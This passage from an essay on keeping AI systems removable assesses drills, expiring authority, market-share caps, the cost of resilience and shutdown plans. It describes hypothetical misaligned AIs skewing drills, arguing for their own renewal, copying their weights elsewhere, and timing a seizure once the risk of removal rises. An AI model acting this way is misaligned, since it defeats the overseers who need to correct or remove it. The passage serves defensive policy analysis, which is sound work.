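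Drills may cause little disruption when the work can wait a day. In the benefits office, a one-day drill would delay about 400 claims in year 1 and 3,100 in year 5, and the AI could clear most of them the next day. Officials would also see from the drills that the staff's capacity was falling from year to year, even if no incident had occurred. Hospitals and air traffic controllers would have to be more careful, perhaps by testing one unit at a time with extra staff on hand.

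A short drill can be falsely reassuring, because staff can put off hard cases until the AI comes back. Managers who want a good result could announce the date early, choose a quiet week or have the AI prepare the files beforehand. A misaligned AI could also skew the results if it helped plan the drill or write it up. Having an outside inspector pick the date would prevent some of this. An occasional drill of several weeks would be a much better test, though far more expensive.

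Drills may also be too rare to keep people in practice. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI after their clinics introduced it, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If they did lose skill, a drill once or twice a year would not prevent such a loss. The drill would reveal it, though, and the organisation could then pay for regular practice.

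### Authority that expires

If an AI's authority ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, inaction leads to removal instead of continued use. Nobody has to prove first that the AI is dangerous, just as Hungarian voters did not have to prove a breach of EU values before replacing their government.

The main drawback is the work of renewal, which can grow quickly. If the department that grants 50 permissions a month made each one last a year, by the fifth year officials would have 2,400 renewals to consider, about ten every working day, on top of 600 new requests. They would probably approve nearly all of them without much thought, as the testers did with Claude Code's requests. It would be better to renew whole roles, such as deciding disability claims, and let small permissions expire when the job ends.

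Even a careful review won't help if removing the AI has become too disruptive. The officials in the numerical example reviewed their AI every year and always kept it. An AI that drafts the case for its own renewal could make that outcome more likely, and its suppliers could lobby for automatic renewal by arguing that the service has become essential.

Linking renewal of the AI's authority to a drill would help. If the staff can't do, say, half of the work without the AI, it gets no new tasks until they can. Ending its authority immediately would be a mistake, because the organisations that failed the drill would be least able to cope without the AI. A freeze on new tasks is milder, so officials might actually enforce it.

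### Limits on one system's share

A cap limits the share of a function that one AI system may perform, for example to half of a country's benefit decisions. The limit does not move with the previous year's figures, and other systems can keep running if one has to be removed. *Into the next generation of digital protection AI resiliency* (2025) makes a related argument using telecommunications, where replacing monopolies with several networks made service much more reliable. It recommends standards for backup and recovery, and a human-controlled kill switch.

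The drawback is that some of the work goes to a worse system. If the best AI makes mistakes in 1 percent of claims and the runner-up in 2 percent, splitting a million claims a year equally between them leads to 5,000 more mistakes than giving them all to the best one. Those mistakes harm claimants, and a politician might find it hard to defend them as a precaution against a danger that may never arise.

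Companies could get around a cap by selling the same model under two names, so regulators would need to apply the cap to the underlying model, much as DORA makes firms consider "closely connected" suppliers. As at the Pentagon, having several suppliers makes it easier to stop using one supplier, but not to stop using AI. To make that easier, the cap would have to cover all AI systems together and reserve some of the work for people, which would cost more.

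### Whether competition allows spare capacity

Most of these defences add to resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risk. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast AI improves. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

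An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, supports the claim about pace with evidence from high-stakes uses of prediction software. In these uses, adoption has lagged decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

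Recent adoption has sometimes been much faster, as at the Pentagon and the software company that He and colleagues studied. Slow adoption would give organisations more time to prepare exits, but each step would also look too small to worry about.

The usual objection to proposals for resilience is that they put whoever adopts them at a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight will lose to rivals that hand more control to AI. They also expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely, so fallback capacity could start to disappear before AI can do the work.

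The underlying problem, which Mengesha (2026) describes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that resilience benefits everyone while its costs fall on a few. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of an AI failure that would cost it $100 million and everyone else $300 million. Spare capacity that would prevent the damage costs $5 million a year. On average, the capacity would save the company only $2 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it, even though society as a whole would save $8 million.

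This is a strong argument against relying on volunteers, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds all competitors. DORA makes every large bank in the EU plan its exits, so a careful bank does not lose out to a careless EU rival. Companies abroad can still undercut these banks, and countries compete too. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national strategy. This seems right for a long contest, in which a country that cannot recover from an AI failure may lose more than it gained by moving fast. It will be less persuasive to a government that expects the contest to be decided within a year.

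Governments have been slow to act even where competition is weak. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours resilience over emergency restrictions on AI companies, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. A benefits office, for example, can't lose claimants to a rival. If each caseworker costs $80,000 a year, keeping 1,000 instead of 400 would cost $48 million a year, or $48 per claim. Legislators could budget for this without any international agreement.

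### What alarms still add

Exit plans deal only with the copy of an AI that an organisation knows about. If the AI has copied its weights to another data centre, that copy keeps running after a bank or ministry switches off its own. Securing the weights against theft makes removal final. It also forces an AI to gain influence through the people who use it, which takes time and gives drills and expiry dates a chance to work.

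Tripwires remain useful because many misaligned AIs may be impatient, or as careless as OpenAI's agents were in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests learning more from such incidents by using five warning levels that rise as evidence builds up. Signs seen only in research count as level 1, isolated incidents in real use as level 2, and repeated incidents with a consistent pattern as level 3. This gives small events some weight, as a cumulative detector does, but it would still miss an AI that people promote for doing good work.

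Shutdown plans are much more useful when an organisation has practised working without the AI, because its leaders can then shut the AI down without causing a second disaster. A working off switch can deter a seizure for years, as it deters Agent-5 from attempting an early coup in AI 2027, but only while people can still bear the consequences of using it.

The balance between the two kinds of defence should depend on who is paying for them. A developer's newest models often have few users, so shutting them down would still cause little disruption, and the developer should put most of its effort into security and tripwires. A hospital or a benefits office can do little to stop the theft of a model's weights, so it should spend more on its own staff and exit plans.

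Defences against entrenchment can also make a sudden seizure more tempting. The AI in the earlier example had reason to wait only while its monthly risk of removal stayed below about 9 percent. Expiry dates and drills might raise that risk to 15 percent, and the AI would then do better to attempt a seizure immediately. An organisation that plans to make its AI easier to remove should therefore check its security and its off switch before announcing the date.
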